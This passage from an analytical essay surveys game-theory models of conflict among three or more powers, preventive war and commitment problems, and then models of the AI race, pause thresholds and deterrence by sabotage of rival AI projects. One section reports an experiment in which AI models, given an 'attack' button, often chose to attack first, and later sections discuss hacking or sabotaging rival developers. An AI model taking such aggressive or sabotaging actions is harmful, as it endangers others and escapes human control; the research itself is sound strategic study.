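Gallop studied disputes over a policy that applies to everybody, rather than over resources. Each of three states has a preferred policy on a line, and the winner of a war imposes its own. Suppose player 1 wants a policy of 0, player 2 wants 0.1 and player 3 wants 1, and player 2 is three times as strong as either of the others. For players 1 and 3, fighting is as bad as having the policy move 0.1 further from the one they prefer. For player 2, it is as bad as a move of 0.5.

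Player 3 can attack player 1 with an even chance of winning, so it rejects any policy below 0.4. Player 1 can attack player 2. Although the two nearly agree, this war would suit player 1 because either winner would impose a policy it likes, so it rejects any policy above 0.175. Player 3 would join that war, and this prospect raises player 1's limit to 0.36, which is still below player 3's minimum of 0.4. No compromise satisfies both, so war follows even though all three know each other's strength and would keep any bargain. Any two of these states alone would have reached a settlement.

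Even so, only 75,051 of the 6,888,000 combinations of strengths, preferences and costs that Gallop simulated, about 1 per cent, ended in war. If the three states are dividing something like territory, there is always a division that all of them prefer to fighting, so the result has little bearing on conquest. It is more relevant to disputes over a common rule, which they cannot split.

The best argument that three powers are safe is that the weaker of any two attackers would foresee being the next victim and refuse to join. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, found that groups of two are almost never safe, and that groups of three are therefore safe unless one member is disproportionately powerful. An earlier version, *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), concluded that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two.

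By the same reasoning, if five powers are nearly equal, three of them can remove the other two and then be safe from one another. A group of four has the same problem. Seven is safe, because it takes at least four members to remove the rest, and a group of four, five or six would itself break up. Acemoglu and colleagues find that when power is fairly equal, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on can last, which excludes Kaplan's minimum of five.

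The leaders of the Soviet Union after Lenin's death in 1924 did not behave this way. Polborn and Polborn recount how Stalin, one of seven Politburo members, first combined with Kamenev and Zinoviev against Trotsky, then with Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky against Kamenev and Zinoviev, while Trotsky stayed out. Stalin removed Trotsky next and finally turned on his remaining allies. Perhaps his partners failed to see what was coming, or perhaps they thought they had a fair chance of winning the last round, which they could reasonably believe if the outcome of battles was uncertain.

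### Three ancient systems

Motin compared three ancient systems, each with three powers, and counted their central wars. These are intense wars that involve most of the great powers and may threaten the survival of at least one. Motin found four among Egypt, the Seleucid Empire and Macedon, three successors of Alexander's empire, from 281 to 202 BC, three among China's Three Kingdoms (AD 214 to 264), and two among the three states that divided China from 535 to 577. That is nine wars in about 170 years, and Motin concludes that tripolar systems are more violent than bipolar or multipolar ones.

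Motin presents this as evidence against Wagner, who supposedly thought three powers were inherently peaceful. But Wagner's main claim was about whether the powers survive, and all three systems kept three great powers for at least four decades.

The Three Kingdoms are a particularly hard case for the formal models. Wei, the largest, had about 35 million of China's 50 million people and 500,000 soldiers. Its rivals Wu and Shu had about 230,000 and 102,000 soldiers shortly before they fell. Wei had more people and more soldiers than both rivals combined, so under the simplest rule of war it should have conquered both at once. It did not destroy Shu until 264, because mountains and the Yangzi protected its rivals, its long borders tied down its troops, and its court was unstable.

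The two weaker powers usually opposed the strongest, as Caplow's theory allows and Schweller's arithmetic suggests. However, Wu declared allegiance to Wei in 217 so it could attack Shu, and only later became Shu's ally. In the sixth century, the two weaker states never openly allied. When a power began to collapse, the others hurried to seize its land. Macedon and the Seleucids secretly agreed to partition Egypt in 203 BC, and Egypt had to appeal to Rome, a power outside the system. In Wagner's game, a state that fears its rival's gains defends the victim. These states had the same fear but took a share of the victim's land instead, perhaps because the victim already seemed too weak to save.

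All three cases had a clear first, second and third power, so they say nothing about three equals.

### Language models with a button marked "attack"

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used AI models as the players. In each period every agent chose to attack or do nothing, without knowing how long the game would last, and any attack ended the game. The prompt ranked attacking while the others did nothing as the best outcome, followed by peace, then mutual attack, and last doing nothing under attack. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini and Claude Sonnet) each played 20 games with two agents and 20 with three. War broke out in 65 per cent of the 80 two-agent games and 81.3 per cent of the 80 three-agent games.

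Some of that increase arises because three agents have three chances to start a war. If the agents of each model had decided independently and been as likely to attack as they were in two-agent games, about 71 per cent of the three-agent games would have ended in war. Most of the remaining increase came from Sonnet, which had no wars in two-agent games but fought in 30 per cent of the three-agent games. Adding a third agent therefore seems to have made at least one model more likely to attack.

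The experiment cannot test balancing, because an attack has no target and agents therefore cannot choose which rival to attack. No agent is stronger than another, since none has any resources, and agents cannot form alliances. Above all, the game ends with the first attack, so a third agent can never come to another's defence. In 59 of the 65 three-agent wars, that attack came in the first period. Public messages cut the war rate to 42.5 per cent, but Chupilkin tried them only with two agents. With three agents, messages might also reduce war, or they might help two agents combine against the third. Chupilkin lists coalitions and shifting capabilities among the features that future versions should add.

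### Three AI developers, or two states and a third

In a truel (a three-way duel) between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, a shot would be an action that removes or cripples a rival, such as breaking into its systems, persuading a government to ban its models, or cutting off its supply of chips. Between states, it could be an export ban, sabotage of an AI project or an attack on data centres. Most of these would weaken a rival without eliminating it, and the rival could retaliate.

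If developers behave like the players in a truel, the two strongest will concentrate on each other and leave the third alone. This requires everyone to know who is strongest. The lead can change within weeks, so a developer that planned to stay safe behind two stronger rivals might end up in front by accident.

Unlike great powers, American companies are also subject to courts that can enforce contracts. Two of them could merge or sign a binding agreement to pool their computing power, and the third would then face the kind of enforceable contract that Wagner thought dangerous. Competition law might forbid the deal, but then the government would be protecting the third company, rather than any balance among the three. A dispute over a common limit on the pace of development would look more like Gallop's model, because all three would have to share one limit.

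Among states, there is hardly a triangle of strength yet. If the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power and China 15, as in Segal's figures for 2025, China and any third power together have at most 25 per cent. Caplow would predict no coalition against the United States, because none could win. A third country might still matter as a pivot, in Dittmer's sense, if it made a component that both others needed and stayed on good terms with both.

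The most serious problem with the truel comparison is that it leaves out growth. A truel has one prize, and a missed shot changes nothing. AI developers can all become more capable and richer at the same time, so each has a better option than attacking. If A, B and C all double their 40, 35 and 25 units, nobody is less safe and all three are better off. But growth also makes waiting riskier than it is in a truel. If A and B double while C stands still, C's share falls from 25 per cent to 14, although it can still give either rival a majority. If A triples while B doubles and C stands still, A becomes predominant without attacking anyone, with 120 units against 95 for the other two together.

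## Unequal growth and preventive war in the models, 1987 to 2016

When one power grows much faster than the rest, the others may attack it before it becomes too strong to stop. Theorists call this preventive war, because the attacker expects to be weaker later. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who believed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Niou and Ordeshook added growth to their balance-of-power theory in 1987 to find out whether the other powers would act in time. Fearon and Powell studied only two states, and asked why the rising one doesn't offer its rival enough to keep the peace.

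### How equal returns can make one actor predominant

Niou and Ordeshook's 1987 model has two periods. In the first, each actor decides how much of its resources to invest and how much to keep for defence. Each invested unit is returned in the second period with w additional units, where w is the same for every actor. Invested units cannot be used for defence in the first period, so an actor that invests too much may not survive to collect the return. The second period follows the one-period theory, in which a predominant actor can destroy all the others and a dispensable one cannot protect itself.

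Suppose A has 120 units, B has 80, C has 60 and D has 40, and w is 4, so every invested unit grows fivefold. All four actors are essential at the start. A, B and C each keep 40 units, as many as D has, and invest the rest.

| Actor | At the start | Kept for defence | Invested | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 40 | 80 | 440 |
| B | 80 | 40 | 40 | 240 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 20 | 140 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

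A finishes with 440 of the 860 units, more than half, although every invested unit grew at the same rate. Each actor has to put the same number of units into defence, which is a third of A's units and all of D's. If all four had invested the same fraction of their resources, their shares would not have changed.

Nobody keeps less than 40, because doing so would leave them open to attack. If C kept 39 while the others kept 40, C and any one partner would have only 79 of the 159 units available for fighting, which is less than half. Nobody would need C as a partner, and the others could destroy it before its investment paid off.

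Growth can also endanger small actors without making any actor predominant. Suppose three actors have 60 units each, two have 30 each, and w is 2. The large actors keep 30 units and invest 30, which gives them 120 each in the second period. The small ones cannot invest, so they still have 30. Both small actors were essential at the start, but they are dispensable in the new division of 120, 120, 120, 30 and 30, as discussed earlier.

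With three actors, the same rule of keeping as much as the smallest one has leads to a simple condition. If the actors are numbered from largest to smallest, nobody becomes predominant as long as

r₁ < r₂ + r₃/(1 + w).

When w is 2, the largest must therefore hold less than the second plus a third of the smallest. Actors with 40, 35 and 25 units meet this condition and finish with 70, 55 and 25. If w is 4, they finish with 100, 75 and 25, so the largest has exactly half, and any higher w makes it predominant. The two leaders therefore have to start closer together when the return on investment is higher, or the largest will become predominant.

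### The actors that move first

Niou and Ordeshook concluded that no actor can become predominant in this way, because the others foresee it and act in the first period. In the four-actor example, B, C and D together have 180 units and can destroy A while it still has 120. A can foresee this too, so it has a strong reason to look for another arrangement.

The attacking coalition may therefore include the largest actor and destroy the smallest. Suppose A and B attack D before anyone invests, and A takes 4 of D's units while B takes 36. The three survivors then hold 124, 116 and 60 units. Each keeps 60 and invests the rest, and they finish with 380, 340 and 60. A has just under half the total, so all three are essential. B needed D's units to keep up with A, even though D threatened nobody.

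A would prefer to give up less, by transferring 2 units to B at the start. A would then finish with 430 units, exactly half of the total, and all four actors would be essential. But B would finish with only 250 units, compared with 340 if it joins A against D. D's survival may depend on which arrangement A and B, the two largest actors, settle on.

The result depends on three strong assumptions. First, everybody must know how fast investments will grow. If B thought that w was 3, it would expect A to finish with 360 of 720 units, exactly half, and would see no reason to act. Second, resources must be transferable, because otherwise A could not give B those 2 units. Third, the others must have a chance to respond after A invests and before it collects. They would have none if the investment were secret or matured almost immediately.

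War also uses up no resources in this model, and there are only two periods. If there were a third period with the same rate of growth, A would have to give away another 32 units to stay at half. By then, if A kept all of its 430 units for defence, B, C and D together could match them but not exceed them. A might promise the second gift when it makes the first, but nothing would oblige it to keep the promise.

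### Why a rising state cannot simply buy peace

War destroys some of what states fight over, so two states that expect to fight can always gain from a bargain. A declining state should therefore be willing to accept a payment instead of attacking, and the rising state should be willing to make it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why such a bargain can fail even if neither state is uncertain about anything.

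Suppose two states share an income of 100 units a year. A war would permanently destroy 10 per cent of it and give the rest to the winner. The rising state would have a 40 per cent chance of winning this year, but a 60 per cent chance from next year on. If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 60 per cent of 90 units, or 54 a year.

If the declining state waits, the rising state will be able to expect 54 units a year from a war and will accept no less, which leaves the declining state at most 46. The rising state can offer its entire income this year as compensation, so the declining state must choose between 100 units now followed by 46 a year, and 54 every year from fighting now. It prefers to fight if it values a unit next year at more than about 85 per cent of a unit this year.

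Both states would be better off with a permanent division of 60 and 40 than with war. The declining state would get 60 units instead of an expected 54, and the rising state would get 40 instead of 36. But the rising state would have no reason to be content with 40 units next year, when a war would be worth 54 to it. The commitment problem is that the declining state knows this, so the rising state's promise to keep the division is worthless to it.

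Powell expressed the point in a general inequality. Let V be the value of all present and future benefits, and let R(t) and D(t) be what the rising and declining states can secure by fighting at time t. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of a unit received in the next period. War follows if

δR(t + 1) − R(t) > V − [R(t) + D(t)].

The left side is the increase in what the rising state can secure by force. The right side is what the two states would save by not fighting. If war destroys a fraction d of the benefits and the rising state's chance of winning goes up once, by Δ, this becomes, for very patient states,

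Δ(1 − d) > d.

The shift has to exceed about 11 percentage points when war destroys 10 per cent of the benefits, and 25 points when it destroys 20 per cent. When war destroys half, no shift is large enough. The shift also has to be fast, because if the rise from 40 to 60 per cent were spread over four years, at 5 points a year, each year's shift would be too small. The declining state could still fight the following year at only slightly worse odds, so the rising state would have to keep offering it good terms.

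Fearon had reached a similar inequality in 1995, but he treated the damage from war as a one-time loss. For a very patient state, such a loss hardly matters compared with benefits that continue forever, so in his model that state would fight over almost any decline. Powell's assumption that war destroys a share of all future benefits seems more realistic for a war that ruins cities or kills much of a workforce, and it makes preventive war considerably less likely.

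### What the declining state fears

A declining state in these models attacks because it expects to have to accept a worse peace later, not because it expects its rival to invade. Fearon's example is the war over Kuwait in 1991. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil for considerable leverage over the American economy.

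Germany's fear of Russian growth before 1914 is another example. A stronger Russia could have pressed harder in the Balkans even if it never attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary, and Austrian leaders thought such pressure endangered their empire's survival. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint to avoid being attacked, but Fearon thought such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

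The declining state has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept harsher terms, its bargaining position would not get worse, and it would not need to fight now. But it can't bind itself, because next year it will prefer accepting those terms to fighting.

If the sources of power can change hands, a rising state may do better by giving some of its new strength to its rival than by keeping it all and being attacked. This is how Fearon interpreted the old European practice of compensation, in which a power that gained territory was expected to let the others make comparable gains. A's gift of 2 units to B has the same purpose, and because it is a transfer of strength rather than a promise, B does not have to trust A afterwards. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the commitment problem to a state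 close to developing superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war beforehand.

In Powell's 1996 model, by contrast, states fought only because they did not know each other's costs. Powell pointed out in a later article that uncertainty does not explain some wars well. In the 1930s, British leaders knew little about Hitler's aims and made increasingly large concessions to find out what would satisfy him. Britain went to war after its leaders had become more certain of what he wanted and had concluded that they could not accept it. Long civil wars are also hard to explain by uncertainty. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time each side presumably knew a good deal about the other.

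### Wars that suit a government and wars that save on arms

Powell extended the argument to politics inside a state. Suppose a ruling faction keeps 80 per cent of the state's income and gives 20 per cent to its rivals. The faction has a 50 per cent chance of staying in power if it makes peace and a 90 per cent chance if it wins a war. Peace would bring the state 50 units, while war would give the state an even chance of winning 90, or 45 on average.

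The state as a whole should choose peace. But the ruling faction can expect about 33 units from war and only 25 from peace, because it may soon be out of office. Its rivals would promise it a larger share after a peaceful settlement, but they could break that promise once they were in power.

Most of these models ignore the cost of keeping up an army, which can also make war attractive. Suppose a state holds half of 100 units but must spend 15 of them every year to deter its rival, leaving it 35. If the winner no longer needs an army, a war with an even chance of victory that destroys 10 per cent of the total is worth 45 on average. The state would rather fight, even though neither side's power is changing.

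Powell quotes a 1953 letter about the growing Soviet nuclear force in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. He doubted that the country could afford deterrence for ever, not that it could work. The United States kept paying for it, which shows that a government can take such a calculation seriously and still decide against war.

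### The advantage of attacking first

Power can shift suddenly even when neither side is growing. Fearon compared two states with a first-strike advantage to two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Repeated dealings don't help, because a man who has been killed can't retaliate later.

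Suppose each of two equal states would win with a probability of 60 per cent if it attacked, but only 40 per cent if it waited for the other to attack. If fighting costs each of them the equivalent of 8 per cent of the disputed territory, neither will be content with less than 52 per cent, and no division gives both that much. If fighting costs 12 per cent, each will be content with 48, and there is room for a settlement. In general, no peaceful division is safe if

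p(attack) − p(defend) > the two states' costs of war added together,

where both probabilities refer to the same state.

Powell showed that a first-strike advantage creates the same problem as preventive war. A state that negotiates passes its chance to strike first to its opponent. In effect, waiting makes it weaker, and if the advantage of striking first is large enough, it will attack instead of negotiating.

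"Offensive advantage" can also mean other things, with different effects. If attackers merely suffer smaller losses than defenders, the range of acceptable bargains narrows but no commitment problem arises. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, and stalemate less likely, states that care most about survival may become more cautious.

Fearon also doubted that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. In July 1914 Europe's governments believed this advantage was large, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then, and striking first had serious political disadvantages. Such an advantage seems more likely to make other disputes harder to settle, because it leaves fewer bargains that both sides can trust. In 1914 it also meant that a few military preparations, made partly to show resolve, were enough to commit both sides to war.

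### Bargaining over the sources of power

In the models so far, power shifts for reasons outside the bargaining. But states often bargain over things that make them stronger, such as territory. Wagner suggested in 1994 that this could lead to war, an intuition that Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) found to be mostly wrong.

In this game, two states divide a territory. One makes a demand in each period, and the other accepts it or goes to war. Each state's chance of winning a war depends on how much territory each held in the period before. As long as this chance changes smoothly with territory, there is always a demand small enough that accepting it is no worse than fighting. The states therefore never fight, and one gradually loses territory to the other through small concessions.

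How far this goes depends on how much territory affects the odds of winning a war. Suppose each additional 1 per cent of the territory raises a state's chance of winning by 2 percentage points. Fearon calls this offence dominance. A state that begins with 55 per cent of the territory has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Suppose also that this state makes the demands, that both states value the next period at 90 per cent of the present one, and that a war would do its rival damage equal to half of what the whole territory yields in one period. By Fearon's formula, the state's share grows a little in each period, and it controls everything by the 23rd. If it had started with less than 45 per cent, it would have had to make the concessions itself, until it had almost nothing left.

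If each additional 1 per cent of territory raises the chance of winning by only half a percentage point, and the other numbers are unchanged, the state making the demands instead ends up with about 60 per cent of the territory whether it starts with 30 or 90. When it starts with 90, its rival has only 10 per cent of the territory but a 30 per cent chance of winning a war. The smaller state can therefore press for more, and the larger state has to give way until their shares are closer to their chances of winning.

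Under offence dominance, a state can still disappear during this peace without a single battle, even though each of its concessions is rational. Fearon found that, largely regardless of who makes the offers, a gradual series of peaceful bargains eliminates or nearly eliminates the weaker side unless the two start out roughly equal.

War becomes possible if a small gain abruptly changes the odds of winning. A mountain pass or a river crossing may be worth little in itself but allow an army to advance much further. Fearon mentions the Golan Heights as an example. The state that wants such territory may promise to ask for nothing else, but it will be tempted to use its new position once it has it. Its opponent may therefore refuse a concession that would be trivial if it did not affect the military balance.

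In Fearon's version, any such jump can lead to war if the states are patient enough and one of them expects more from a war than from the present division. Powell found that this result again depends on treating the cost of war as a single sum. If war instead destroys a fraction d of all the benefits, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to ensure fighting, which is the same threshold as for a preventive war. For example, if war destroys 10 per cent of the benefits, the jump must be at least about 11 points. Powell considered jumps of that size less plausible than small ones, and few mountain passes can be that valuable on their own.

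Neither Fearon nor Powell included a third state. In Wagner's game, where conquest is also gradual, an attacker has to stop before it reaches half of the total because another power will intervene. A third power might likewise stop a series of small concessions, if it noticed them in time and was not extracting concessions of its own.

### Many states with randomly shifting power

Adding a third state does not by itself bring back war when all the states can bargain freely. *Multilateral War Bargaining* (Krainin 2014) models three players who know everything about each other and bargain only once. They always avoid war, but the threat of war determines which players form a coalition. A stronger ally makes a coalition's threats more effective but demands a larger share of the gains, so a state does not always want the strongest partner. The three states in Gallop's model could go to war under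 similar conditions, but they were bargaining over a common policy that they could not divide.

The result changes when strength varies over time. *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) models any number of countries that bargain repeatedly while their military strength changes, partly at random and partly according to how much they consume. In the model, if the countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and quickly spreads to the rest.

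Patience can lead to war in these models, although people usually think of it as a help to cooperation. In the example of the two states with a shared income, the declining state attacked only if it cared enough about the future. An impatient one would have taken the 100 units and accepted smaller payments later. Random changes make the danger greater over a long period. If the chance of a dangerously large shift were only 2 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in fifty years would be about 64 per cent.

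Krainin and Wiseman found that equal military strength helps less patient countries stay at peace, and so does a mechanism that preserves existing inequalities. A stable hierarchy may therefore be safer than a system in which the weaker countries are catching up.

Varying the number of countries had no consistent effect on peace in their model. This does not refute Wagner's result for three powers, which concerns survival in a world without growth, but his ranking may not hold for countries that grow at different rates. Equality among four countries may help to prevent war but still leave one of them dispensable if its strength slips. Existing inequalities are also hard to preserve. In Niou and Ordeshook's example of investment, A's share of all resources rose from 40 to 51 per cent in one period, although every actor earned the same return.

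## Game models of the AI race, 2013 to 2026

A power in a race to build AI may have to fear its rivals' mistakes as well as their strength, because an accident by the winner could harm everyone. Niou and Ordeshook's models include only the threat from rivals' strength. In 2013, researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute built one of the first game models of an AI race, with a trade-off between speed and safety. Most later models keep this trade-off, and most leave out alliances, which were the main subject of the older theory.

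### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

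A team receives 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. The extra risk of disaster matters only if the team wins, so it costs ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

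s = µ/(en),

and the probability of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same.

When µ is 2 and enmity is 1, the formulas for the three cases that Armstrong and colleagues studied give these probabilities of disaster, in per cent:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows them all |
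|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| Three | 33 | 50 | 53 |
| Five | 60 | 67 | 67 |

Knowledge increases the risk here because a weak team that knows it is weak will take more risks. When every team knows all the capabilities, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, e, so a close race is very dangerous. With three teams, reducing e from 1 to 0.5 lowers the probability of disaster from 53 to 32 per cent when every team knows all the capabilities, and from 33 per cent to zero when no team knows any.

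Adding teams can reduce the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ at 6 and e at 0.5, the probability of disaster falls from 2.1 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five.

Armstrong and colleagues still thought that encouraging teams to merge was usually the most helpful way to change the number of teams. This is almost the opposite of Kaplan's advice to keep at least five powers, because the two theories address different dangers. If actors with 40 and 35 units merge, there may be fewer accidents, but the third actor, with 25, then faces a predominant actor with 75.

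### Whether rivals should see each other's progress

Later work complicates the result about knowledge. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites a 2024 model by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager as an example of how changing what rivals know can promote cooperation. It also cites a model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) on the effect of changing the cost of computing power. In a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues, a developer that waits can learn more about a risky technology before using it.

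In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, while safety research advances at a constant fraction g of the maximum speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

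Suppose that profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms race, that g is one half, and that the risk of disaster does not depend on how far the leader is ahead of safety research. If both firms keep level with safety research, their profits grow by only 5 per cent a year, but they run no risk. Both therefore do better by slowing down if the risk of disaster from racing is above 5 per cent a year. Even then they may race, because a firm that slows down alone loses ground and is still exposed to the risk its rival creates. So over a range of risks, racing and restraint are both equilibria.

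Secrecy is harmful in this model. Each firm holds back partly because its rival would respond if it sped up, and a firm that can hide its progress for a few months can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once, so they cannot respond to anything they learn later. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can respond to each other seems closer to the present situation, in which companies release new models every few weeks, though they keep some of their strongest ones private.

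### Two states and a moratorium

Recent models of states usually have two players, the United States and China. In the one by Abraham and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, each country either develops AI at its normal pace or accelerates by spending less on safety. Both accelerate if being first is worth more than the perceived risks. If it is worth less, they may still accelerate, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable.

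Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, starts with a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, in which both countries sabotage each other although cooperation would bring the highest growth. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of striking first, and each makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated play is a little surprising, because players who meet again can often sustain cooperation by threatening to punish cheating. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI systems that pursue unintended goals.

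*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, treats the race as a trust dilemma. Both states prefer joint restraint to a race, but each will hold back only if it expects the other to. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, calculates when the situation changes from one kind of game to another. In its model, two states decide whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at almost every economically relevant task. A state receives 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage. If the superintelligence is uncontrolled, both states lose C.

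A state that wins after pausing causes no catastrophe, while one that wins by racing has a safety level s of 0.85, which means a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Racing improves a state's odds by an amount that depends on B = (1 − s)/σ, where σ is uncertainty about the technology. Let P be a state's chance of winning when both follow the same policy. It will pause if its rival pauses when

C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − e^−B)/(1 − s) − 1,

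and it will pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ sW(1 − P)(e^B − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.

In these two formulas, e is the base of natural logarithms, not enmity. If the states are evenly matched, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, and both pause if it is more than 8.9 times as bad. Between the thresholds, they may both race or both pause, depending on what each expects the other to do.

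If one state is ahead and would win 90 per cent of the time, both race when C is below about 1, and both pause when it is above about 3.7. In between, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. A clear lead thus rules out a joint pause in some cases where evenly matched states could have agreed on one. But when C is between 3.7 and 8.9, a clear lead makes a joint pause certain, because the leader no longer needs to trust the laggard.

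A smaller prize also helps. If W is 0.7, the thresholds for evenly matched states fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. However, one of the states still wins in the end even if both "pause", so a pause in this model is more like a careful race than a moratorium, and the alternative is a reckless race.

Roussel and colleagues accept that the world has more than two powers, but they consider two players enough, an assumption they call "legitimized by the immense concentration of computational infrastructure and talent required for ASI" (artificial superintelligence). They expect more players to make a moratorium harder but did not calculate the effect. Their formula for the odds of winning extends easily to several equal states. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the threshold at which a state will join a pause that all the others observe rises from 1.6 with two states to about 2.5 with three and 3.1 with five.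 The threshold at which a state will pause while all the others race rises from 8.9 with two states to about 12 with three and 15 with five.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Both states in Root's first game would be better off without sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. If any state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, and the expectation of this should deter states from trying. The paper calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

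The reasoning resembles that of preventive war, since rivals cannot rely on a leader's promise not to use superintelligence against them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that rivals could sabotage the leader's project, because data centres for the strongest models are too large and hot to put underground easily, the laboratories' security is weak, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. They particularly want states to deter fully autonomous AI research, which might turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. To prevent hasty attacks, they want states to keep discussing what would provoke sabotage, to escalate in steps, and to verify each other's projects.

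*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raised what is probably the most serious objection to deterrence by sabotage. A state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so the threat may not deter it. Suppose success is worth 100 to a state, and halting and being sabotaged are both worth nothing. Even if sabotage works nine times out of ten, continuing is worth 10 on average. Nuclear retaliation deters because it would leave the attacker far worse off than if it had not attacked.

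Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a state that refuses to stop. That state would have to divert resources to protecting its data centres, and it might avoid the research methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it ignored early warnings, its rivals would learn how determined it was. They also doubt that any state would carry on if it expected such a strong response. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a leader, but rivals would need to be able to repeat it for as long as the leader kept trying.

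*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by one of the three RAND critics, argues that the threat is not credible because neither country has the non-nuclear means to carry it out. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that progress is also hard to observe from outside. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a policy of timely sabotage depends on good visibility more than most policies do.

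### Who pays for enforcement when there are several rivals

If a leader has only one rival, only that rival can stop it. If it has several, each may leave the job to the others. Suppose that stopping the leader gives each rival a payoff of 100, that sabotage reduces the saboteur's payoff by 20, and that one saboteur is enough. A single rival always acts. Two rivals that cannot coordinate have an equilibrium in which each acts 80 per cent of the time, which leaves a 4 per cent chance that neither does. With four rivals, the chance that nobody acts is 12 per cent. If sabotage reduces the saboteur's payoff by 50 instead of 20, that chance is 25 per cent with two rivals and 40 per cent with four.

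In other equilibria, one rival always acts and the others wait. The power closest to the leader is a natural candidate to act, since it may have the most to lose and the best means of attack. Other measures, such as cutting off the supply of chips, might work only if several states take part. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which uses AI models to simulate a dispute between the United States and Denmark over Greenland, includes a similar threshold. NATO can restrain its strongest member only if enough of the others enforce the rules, so each must believe that the rest will join in.

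More rivals also mean more chances of a mistaken attack. If each rival had a 5 per cent chance a year of wrongly concluding that the leader was about to break away, and these errors were independent, the yearly chance of at least one false alarm would be 5 per cent with one rival and 19 per cent with four. With four rivals, the victim also might not know which one attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on identifying the saboteur, since its purpose is to disable the project, but a victim that blames the wrong power may start a second conflict.

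A coalition of saboteurs also has no spoils to share, unlike the attackers in the older models. Suppose A, B and C have 40, 35 and 25 units, and sabotage reduces A to 20. The shares are then 25, 44 and 31 per cent. B's and C's shares each rise by a quarter even if B carries out all the sabotage, so C has little reason to help. C should also want the sabotage to stop before A falls below 10 units, because B would then be predominant. C has the same reason to protect a weakened A in Wagner's game.

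### Hardware in place of gifts

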